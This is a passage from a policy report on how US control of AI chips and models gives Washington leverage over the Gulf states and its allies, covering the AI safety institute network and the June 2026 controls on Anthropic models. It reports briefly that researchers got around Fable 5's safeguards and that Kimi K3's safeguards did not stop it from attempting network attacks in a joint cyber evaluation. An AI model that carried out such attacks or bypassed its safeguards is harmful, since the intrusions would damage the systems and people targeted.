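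Most domestic critics thought the government had given away too much. The July 2026 rule promised a favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency from a company affiliated with Trump's family. Senator Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify (ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The investment makes it harder to read the rule simply as a reward for good security, though it does not prove that anybody bought better treatment.

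### Whether the Gulf states would have agreed anyway

The UAE's ambassador has said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. If that was true from the start, Washington traded chips for promises that required the UAE to give up nothing.

The investment pledges are the weakest evidence of leverage. Gulf sovereign wealth funds need places to invest, and American AI companies were an obvious choice. The UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and a stake in an American data centre is a normal investment even if a government calls it a concession. The pledges may have changed the timing or amount of investment, but the headline figure of $1.4 trillion does not show by how much.

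G42's removal of Huawei equipment is better evidence. The company had earlier chosen Huawei, so it had to replace working hardware, and it did this after talks with American officials. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, later described an effort of more than two years to prove that G42 was a reliable partner. The ambassador made his statement after the change, when his government had a strong reason to present the choice as its own.

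American pressure probably also worked by changing what G42 wanted. G42 hoped to build some of the world's largest data centres, for which it needed American chips and customers, and its ties to Huawei made both harder to get. This kind of leverage can work even when the partner is happy with the deal.

### Huawei as an outside option

Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh. A War on the Rocks article argues that Gulf buyers used Huawei's presence to negotiate better prices and terms with American providers, whose reviews took longer, but it found no documented wave of customers moving to Huawei. Huawei's usefulness in these negotiations does not show that it could replace 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

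Huawei's chips are also weaker. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, cites an estimate from early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 60 per cent of an Nvidia H100's performance at running trained models. The H100 is older than the chips now going to the Gulf. However, the estimate is nearly two years old, and Huawei's chips may have improved since.

More recent evidence is indirect. *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, an article on the German-language news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that by May 2026 companies had applied for American permission to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. BIS also rejected requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Since China's largest technology companies wanted so many American chips, including for sites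 abroad, Huawei probably had few good chips of its own to spare for Riyadh or Abu Dhabi.

Chinese buyers' applications are an imperfect measure of what Huawei can supply. Companies may ask for more chips than they need when they expect refusals, very few of the approved chips had reached China by July, and Beijing had at first blocked imports. Even if chips are scarce, China could decide to send some to the Gulf for political reasons.

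Even a good Huawei chip would replace only part of what the Gulf states stand to lose, because much of their new capacity is for American customers. OpenAI is helping to develop the Abu Dhabi site, xAI planned a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and Humain has set aside 50 of its latest 84 megawatts for an unnamed American client. These companies would be unlikely to use Huawei chips if their hosts switched. Huawei would be a much better alternative for a Gulf government that mainly wanted to run Arabic chatbots for its ministries.

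### Once the chips are installed

War on the Rocks points out that the Gulf arrangements are commercial and regulatory, with no treaty behind them, and that compliance can look strict on paper but fail in practice. For example, someone might copy a model's weights out of a secure system, or a contractor might bring banned equipment back in. Revoking a licence would not recover the copied weights. The article recommends contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing quota after a violation and restore it once the violation is fixed.

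Washington's best protection against cheating is that both countries want more chips. Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. The November 2025 approval covered less than a tenth of that, so cheating over the first shipment would put the rest at risk. The July 2026 rule also leaves BIS's restrictions on particular uses in force, so G42 presumably cannot ignore the later limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

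But each new data centre also gives the host some leverage. If Washington cut off G42, it would now hurt Microsoft, which plans to have spent $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of 2029, and any American developer that relied on Emirati capacity. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) adds that Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. American military bases in the UAE have also become more important since the war with Iran began. In the model, K (what the supplier loses by carrying out a threat) rises as the partnership grows.

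G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. By then, according to BIS's explanation of the July rule, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Registering the company in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares.

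American ownership would harm G42 far more than replacing Huawei servers did. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them control over their data, and an American owner would expose that data to American warrants. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want a bargaining chip for other negotiations, a stake in the company, or simply a date on which to review the arrangement. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, so it is at least taking the demand seriously.

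## The network of AI safety institutes after the change in American policy

In the Gulf, the American government asked for security commitments and licensed chips once it had them. With the allies that had been testing AI models alongside it, it reduced its involvement instead. From 2025 it kept its specialists away from a summit in Paris, removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name and let Britain take over running the institutes' joint network, though it stayed a member. It did not publicly tie any of this to chips or cloud services. The network is therefore a good test of what a supplier gets when it neglects cooperation without openly using its allies' access to compute as leverage.

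### Ten members in San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its specialists first met that November in San Francisco. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the initial members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement behind the network but were not initial members.

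The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was the network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* describes pledges of just over $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text that people can use for fraud or abuse). The United States promised $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Foundations and an industry-backed fund offered the rest. The total seems to include only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The Trump administration froze foreign aid when it took office and later closed USAID, so the American share probably lapsed.

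The members had also finished their first joint test, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it makes things up when answering from a supplied text. The test did not cover dangerous abilities. Its aim was to find out whether different institutes would get the same result from the same model, and small differences in method affected the results. The members planned a broader exercise before the Paris summit in February 2025.

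On the same day, the United States announced that a domestic taskforce, led by its own institute, would do the more sensitive work of testing models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. So even the Biden administration did not rely on the network for the tests it cared about most, which limits how much the other members could lose when the United States turned its attention elsewhere.

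### Who signed in Paris

The Trump administration cancelled the US institute's trip to Paris less than three weeks after taking office. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) relies on unnamed sources, who said that trips by other Commerce and Homeland Security officials were cancelled too. Because the plans already existed, the institute's absence can't be explained by a new administration not having got round to sending anyone.

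Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit, said there that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and criticised the EU's online-content and privacy laws (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe.

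| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three totals come from CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, which counts regional blocs as well as countries. Signatures are a poor guide to policy because the declarations are not binding, so a government can sign one without changing its policy. The United States signed in New Delhi even though Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI there.

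The International AI Safety Report requires a little more of governments, because they put their names to a long scientific assessment of AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, coordinated the first edition, which appeared a week before the Paris summit. The United States backed that edition but did not back the second, published in February 2026. Britain's institute continued to provide the report's secretariat.

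### Britain's refusal

Britain is the most likely example of an ally that followed Washington in Paris, but its government denied this. A spokesperson said "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government objected that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, gave the same explanation in nearly the same words.

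Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite of the American one. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, whereas Britain wanted more in it about hard questions. But a government that wanted to please Washington would also need a public reason of its own, and Britain's was vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

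John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought that Britain was aligning itself with the United States, but also that it had already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, by Critch and Luke, links the decision to the government's "number one mission" of economic growth. These motives all favoured the same choice, so it is impossible to tell from Britain's conduct alone which of them was decisive.

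The eight members of the network other than Britain and the United States all signed, though they buy compute from the same American companies as Britain. This suggests that reliance on American compute does not explain Britain's refusal. Singapore is the strongest evidence, because it signed despite having more reason than Britain to court Washington over chips. A month earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had capped Singapore's chip imports but not Britain's, and Trump's officials had yet to decide whether to keep the rule.

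Britain may still have been courting Washington over trade. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate because it wanted to stay on good terms with him. Trade is at least as plausible a source of pressure as compute, though nobody has produced a demand linking either to the declaration.

### Dropping the word "safety"

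Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute changed its name only in June, so Britain did not copy an American decision, but it could have anticipated one. According to CSIS, rumours were already circulating in Paris that the US institute would drop the word "safety".

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced the change to CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The remit changed less than this complaint suggests, since CAISI would still sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

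Two other tasks affected partners more. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden back doors, and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign institutes that wanted to compare test results with CAISI were now dealing with a body whose job included opposing their governments' rules.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, cite a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes it to the network's evolving priorities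 and still lists the United States as a member.

The network's new name is the change most likely to have been a concession to Washington. Renaming the network was easy for the members, so even a small chance of keeping CAISI involved would have justified it. If so, they were responding to the possible loss of American expertise and attention, a form of leverage unrelated to chips. But Britain may equally have wanted the change for its own reasons, since it had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name ten months earlier. Without an account of who proposed the new name, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

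The US government continued to remove the word "safety" at home. In 2026, NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and its new goals included AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). The allies were less consistent. Singapore and Canada still had institutes with "safety" in their names in mid-2026, and Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, more than five months after Washington had abandoned the term. France had chosen "evaluation and security" for its institute before the Paris summit. A shared fear of losing access to compute would not produce such varied choices.

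### The work that went on

The other members kept testing without the United States. Singapore led a second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The network's reports on both exercises list nine participants, every member except the United States.

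CAISI's absence cannot have hurt these exercises much. Testing open-weight models requires no developer's permission, and testing a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train one. The members lost skilled colleagues, some of whom they could replace, and whatever CAISI had learned from its agreements with American developers, most of which they could not.

American work remained important to the network. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide builds mainly on the American publication NIST AI 800-2. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote accompanying papers,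 and the members planned to take up AI agents next.

The United States gave up the chair but still supplied much of the method. UK AISI describes the guide as covering how to measure a model, but not which results should delay its release. That suits an American government hostile to regulation, but it would also suit the other members, who have different laws and would struggle to agree on anything stronger.

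### Deliberate neglect or disorder at home

Some of what the partners experienced was plainly American policy. The Paris trips were cancelled deliberately, and the Commerce Department published the instruction to CAISI to resist foreign regulation. The trouble at CAISI in 2026 looks more like disorder than policy.

Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes the turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns lost his job leading CAISI in April 2026, four days after starting. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST stepped in temporarily. The letter also cites press reports that CAISI had been prevented from publishing assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna opposes the administration, and his main worry was that CAISI had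 stopped reporting on propaganda in Chinese models, work the administration itself had ordered.

A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department similarly recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

If Commerce could not release findings about a Chinese rival that it had strong political reasons to publicise, its failure to answer a foreign institute's message can be explained without a strategic motive. None of this singled out a particular ally. The administration still engaged with its allies, but its focus had moved to sales. *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Kratsios told digital ministers from several Asian countries that "American AI is open for business".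 In New Delhi six months later, he offered partners a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, to help them use AI in public services.

### Did dependence change what the partners did?

Many allied governments became less interested in regulating AI during this period. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, an issue brief from another Washington think tank, attributes the change to slow economic growth at home, which politicians hoped AI would reverse. It cites the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, a Canadian taskforce on AI strategy and Singapore's national strategy. On this account, the allies and Washington adopted similar policies because they had the same kind of aims.

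That explanation fits the evidence better than fear over compute, but it is a little too simple. Governments can want growth and also welcome Washington's approval, and ministers would rather cite the first motive. Drezner's selection problem also applies, because a private warning that worked would leave much the same record as voluntary agreement.

Dependence had a clearer effect in pushing allies away from the United States. The Atlantic Council reports that partners fear Washington might use a "kill switch", shutting down AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement, and that this fear is increasing European support for home-grown technology. Scott found that officials in close allied countries were talking openly in the summer of 2025 about decoupling from the United States on AI. The threat model predicts this reaction from a partner that feels exposed but has no clear demand to satisfy.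 As of early 2026, though, the Atlantic Council still considered a real shift of government contracts away from American companies "more a risk than a reality".

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The best evidence against a general American withdrawal is a joint evaluation that the British and American institutes published on 23 July 2026, the same month CAISI lost its second director of the year. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) assessed how well a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI could attack computer systems. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th.

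One of the two tests the institutes used was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn each one into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, up to running code of its choice on the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a break-in at a company. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

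| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model | Most cyber-capable American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

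K3 was thus well behind the leading American models, but it completed the whole network attack once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The safeguard failure is probably the more worrying finding because anyone would soon be able to download the model, and the British government has as much reason to care about it as the American government.

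The institutes rightly call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, so its overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. A real break-in would also be harder than the simulated one, in which the company had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty and there was a deliberate route to the end.

Under the definitions used here, this was safety cooperation, because the two institutes worked together to find out what a model could do. It was also the kind that the Trump administration had the most reason to allow, because CAISI's remit included evaluating adversaries' systems, and the headline finding, that a Chinese model trailed American ones, was welcome in Washington. The two institutes did not need the wider network for this, since they had worked together since a 2024 partnership agreement, which ITPro's *US and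 UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported at the time.

Just Security observes that K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI, whose published work had covered only American systems until 2026. This change in AISI's work does not by itself show that Washington drew Britain into its rivalry with China. K3 had just overtaken the best open-weight model on these tests, so AISI would have had good reason to examine it without American encouragement.

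The assessment shows where Britain depends on American goodwill. Anyone could test K3, but the institutes compared it with closed American models run with their safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. AISI has also lost some of its early access to unreleased American models. Without American models for comparison, AISI could still have reported that K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, but it would have known much less about how unusual that was.

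### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Six days before the K3 assessment, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China was offering a forum to countries outside the network at a time when the United States was losing interest in such bodies.

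On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi had met, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

The United States agreed to an incident channel with its main rival while refusing that rival its best chips. Such a channel is a form of safety cooperation, so the administration's coolness towards the network cannot come from a complete lack of interest in AI dangers. The administration seems to prefer talks with one other government, where it does not have to bargain with eight or nine.

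The allies have no evident place in this arrangement. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model and Beijing used the channel, a British or Japanese institute would learn of it only from Washington, unless Beijing told it separately. The United States therefore gains a new ability to share or withhold early warning of an accident, and an ally cannot replace that warning by buying chips elsewhere.

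## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, with no exception for allies. Anthropic's customers lost a working service within hours, whereas a country refused new chips can keep using the ones it has. Officials do not appear to have asked allied governments for anything in return.

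### Project Glasswing before the controls

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing. According to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

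Most of Anthropic's partners for Claude Mythos were American, though a South Korean telecoms company was reportedly one too. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described Britain as the only other country with access arrangements, made through AISI. The talks were meant to give British firms, especially in finance, supervised early use of the model. Foreign access depended on whom Anthropic chose to work with, and the US government did not require a licence for it until June.

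### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards.

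That Friday, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of those safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It shut off both models for all customers, but its older models stayed available.

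Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
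| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

### The legal basis

Lutnick used a confidential "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to obtain a licence. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that regulation could cover a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for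 using these grounds against every foreigner.

Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export, even though the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user sends text and gets text back. Doing so went against three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, and Congress had still not passed the bill to extend BIS's powers to remote access.

American law treats revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt hardly reveals the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay doubts that this would be enough, because the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though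 engineers can reverse-engineer that version too.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. On that reading, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but to block all foreign use it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

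Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Even if the legal theory behind the export-control letter was doubtful, Anthropic obeyed it the day it received it. Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that Washington had no domestic institutions for making internet companies cut off another country, but the letter served that purpose in June 2026.

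### Why Americans lost access too

The directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, it would still have broken the rule each time a French engineer in Texas used one of the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by blocking all users.

Business customers would have had the same difficulty. An American company might build Fable 5 into a sales tool that its staff in several countries use without knowing which model answers them. National Law Review advised companies to trace all such connections and identify the foreign nationals who could reach the model through them.

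### No ally on the trusted list

According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex of 26 June covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. In *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, Fatimah (2026) also described the companies as American but said it was unclear which would qualify. No allied government or testing institute appears to have been included.

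The exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. A British engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but one at AISI in London would have needed a licence, even though AISI had helped test the public version's safeguards only weeks earlier.

Access abroad stayed limited after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government to readmit Glasswing's "international partners", and the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. Anthropic had always restricted Mythos, so the delay cannot be attributed entirely to the US government. AISI, however, kept working with developers. In late July it was testing models with the developers' cyber filters switched off, which it says it can do as a trusted testing partner.

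An executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the directive may matter more than the June controls. It created a standing, voluntary review of new frontier models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the review lets the US government see models before any other trusted partner. An allied institute that used to test a model alongside the Americans could now have to wait for them to finish.

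### A cut-off without a demand

Lutnick addressed both letters to Anthropic, and the public demands were also directed at the company. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as hoping Anthropic would fix the problem so that the department could lift the control. Officials worried that Mythos had reached partners too close to China, reportedly meaning the South Korean company. Washington might have turned that worry into a security condition for Seoul, but nothing published shows that it did. Drezner's work on threats suggests that a private demand to an ally would leave little trace. But the talks with Anthropic are enough to explain why the controls ended when they did.

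No concession could have lowered an ally's chance of losing supply on 12 June. Britain's AISI had spent time testing Fable's safeguards, yet Britain lost the model along with governments that had done nothing. An ally that offered joint testing or incident reports during the 18 days of controls would have had no reason to expect access in return, because the decision depended on a dispute between the Commerce Department and an American company.

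Anthropic, by contrast, knew roughly what would end the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic itself listed earlier access for government testers, quick notice of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and a large allocation of compute for government research. These are forms of safety cooperation, and Washington got them by withholding permission to export. However, Anthropic had already worked with government testers for almost two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway.

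Even Anthropic's case would have given an ally little idea of what to expect. On 22 June, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Axios could not find out why the government controlled Mythos 5 but not OpenAI's model (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). An ally could try to show that it handled such models safely if the rule was about dangerous capability, but it would have nothing to offer if the rule was about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

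The cut-off could still help Washington in a later negotiation because allies now know it can switch off a model, though they also saw it back down in less than three weeks.

### What it cost Americans

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been out for three days, so that number probably includes many people who had never used it. Customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. For most of them, the immediate harm was interrupted work and the expense of checking their systems.

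Within two days, the disruption had still led more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, to sign a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle, since a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

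Anthropic had few friends in the administration, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the control. An equally abrupt order against a company the administration liked better would probably have met more resistance inside the government. Domestic opposition does not fully explain the reversal, because by then Anthropic had also strengthened its safeguards and made its commitments.

Much of the domestic cost came from the crude way Anthropic had to comply. If developers learn to verify who their users are, the government could cut off only foreigners next time. This would lower K in the threat model and make the threat to allies more credible, although developers would still lose their foreign revenue. The second letter was already a step in this direction, because it readmitted American institutions first.

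### How allies responded

Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

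Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was probably a response, perhaps a misguided one, to a security problem, and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The order came with no demand, which supports his reading. Even so, a ministry still loses the model when the cutoff is unintended, and it has less idea how to prevent a repeat than it would after a deliberate one.

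American think tanks expected foreign customers to look for other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* compares the episode with earlier controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, which encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. CEPA says that European and Asian customers are already turning to less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but showing that many have moved would require figures on cancelled contracts.

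### Woodward and Rogoyski's proposals

*Sovereign by necessity*, an August 2026 preprint by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, gives the fullest advice to dependent states. They think almost no country can catch up with the American and Chinese developers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, about what it takes to train a frontier model in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars, and the owner has to keep reinvesting. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries and keep open-weight models in reserve.

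The guarantees would resemble agreements on security of supply in energy and defence. Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off. When developers have to close access to others, they could keep it open for allied cyber agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Either measure would have been useful in June, when the allies had no warning or exemption.

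Woodward and Rogoyski also give a reason to doubt such promises. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They conclude that such assurances are never fully credible. A guarantee could still be worth having if Washington faced a definite penalty for breaking it, such as having to pay compensation.

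Asking for a guarantee also invites demands in return. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions such as limits on working with Chinese technology, as the UAE did. An ally that was neglected in June could then face an explicit demand, and judging by the Gulf deals, it would more likely concern security or investment than model testing.

By one estimate, a national facility for running models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would serve government departments and critical infrastructure but could not train a frontier model. Its chips would usually be American, but having such a facility is still safer for an ally than relying on a hosted model.

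### How good the open-weight fallback is

Open-weight models trail closed ones, but perhaps not by much. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

British tests give a rough idea of what that delay means in cyber work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a National Cyber Security Centre finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. If progress was steady, a leading model completes 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as the leading model of five to seven months earlier. The Kimi K3 assessment found a similar ratio on a different test.

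A ministry could accept that for most of its work, because sorting security alerts, deciding which flaws to repair first and reviewing ordinary code do not require the newest model. The newest model matters much more to a team trying to find unknown flaws before a well-equipped attacker does. The attacker can also use the open model after removing its safeguards.

Running a model of this size takes many chips as well as the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s at 80 gigabytes per chip. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 chips. That is a small order for a government, but the data centre has to be running before the cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and to practise switching over.

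Governments may also hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, and Beijing could withhold future versions. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing American start-ups objected on 22 July, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights. Restricting these models would have domestic drawbacks. If Washington did it anyway and extended the rules to allies, it would control their access to both the closed models and some of the alternatives.

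A bank that loses Mythos 5 can do some of the same work with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but an institute like AISI has to test Mythos 5 itself to find out what it can do. Building data centres in Britain would not have helped British testers when Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to them first.

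## The United Kingdom: a suspended technology deal and withheld models

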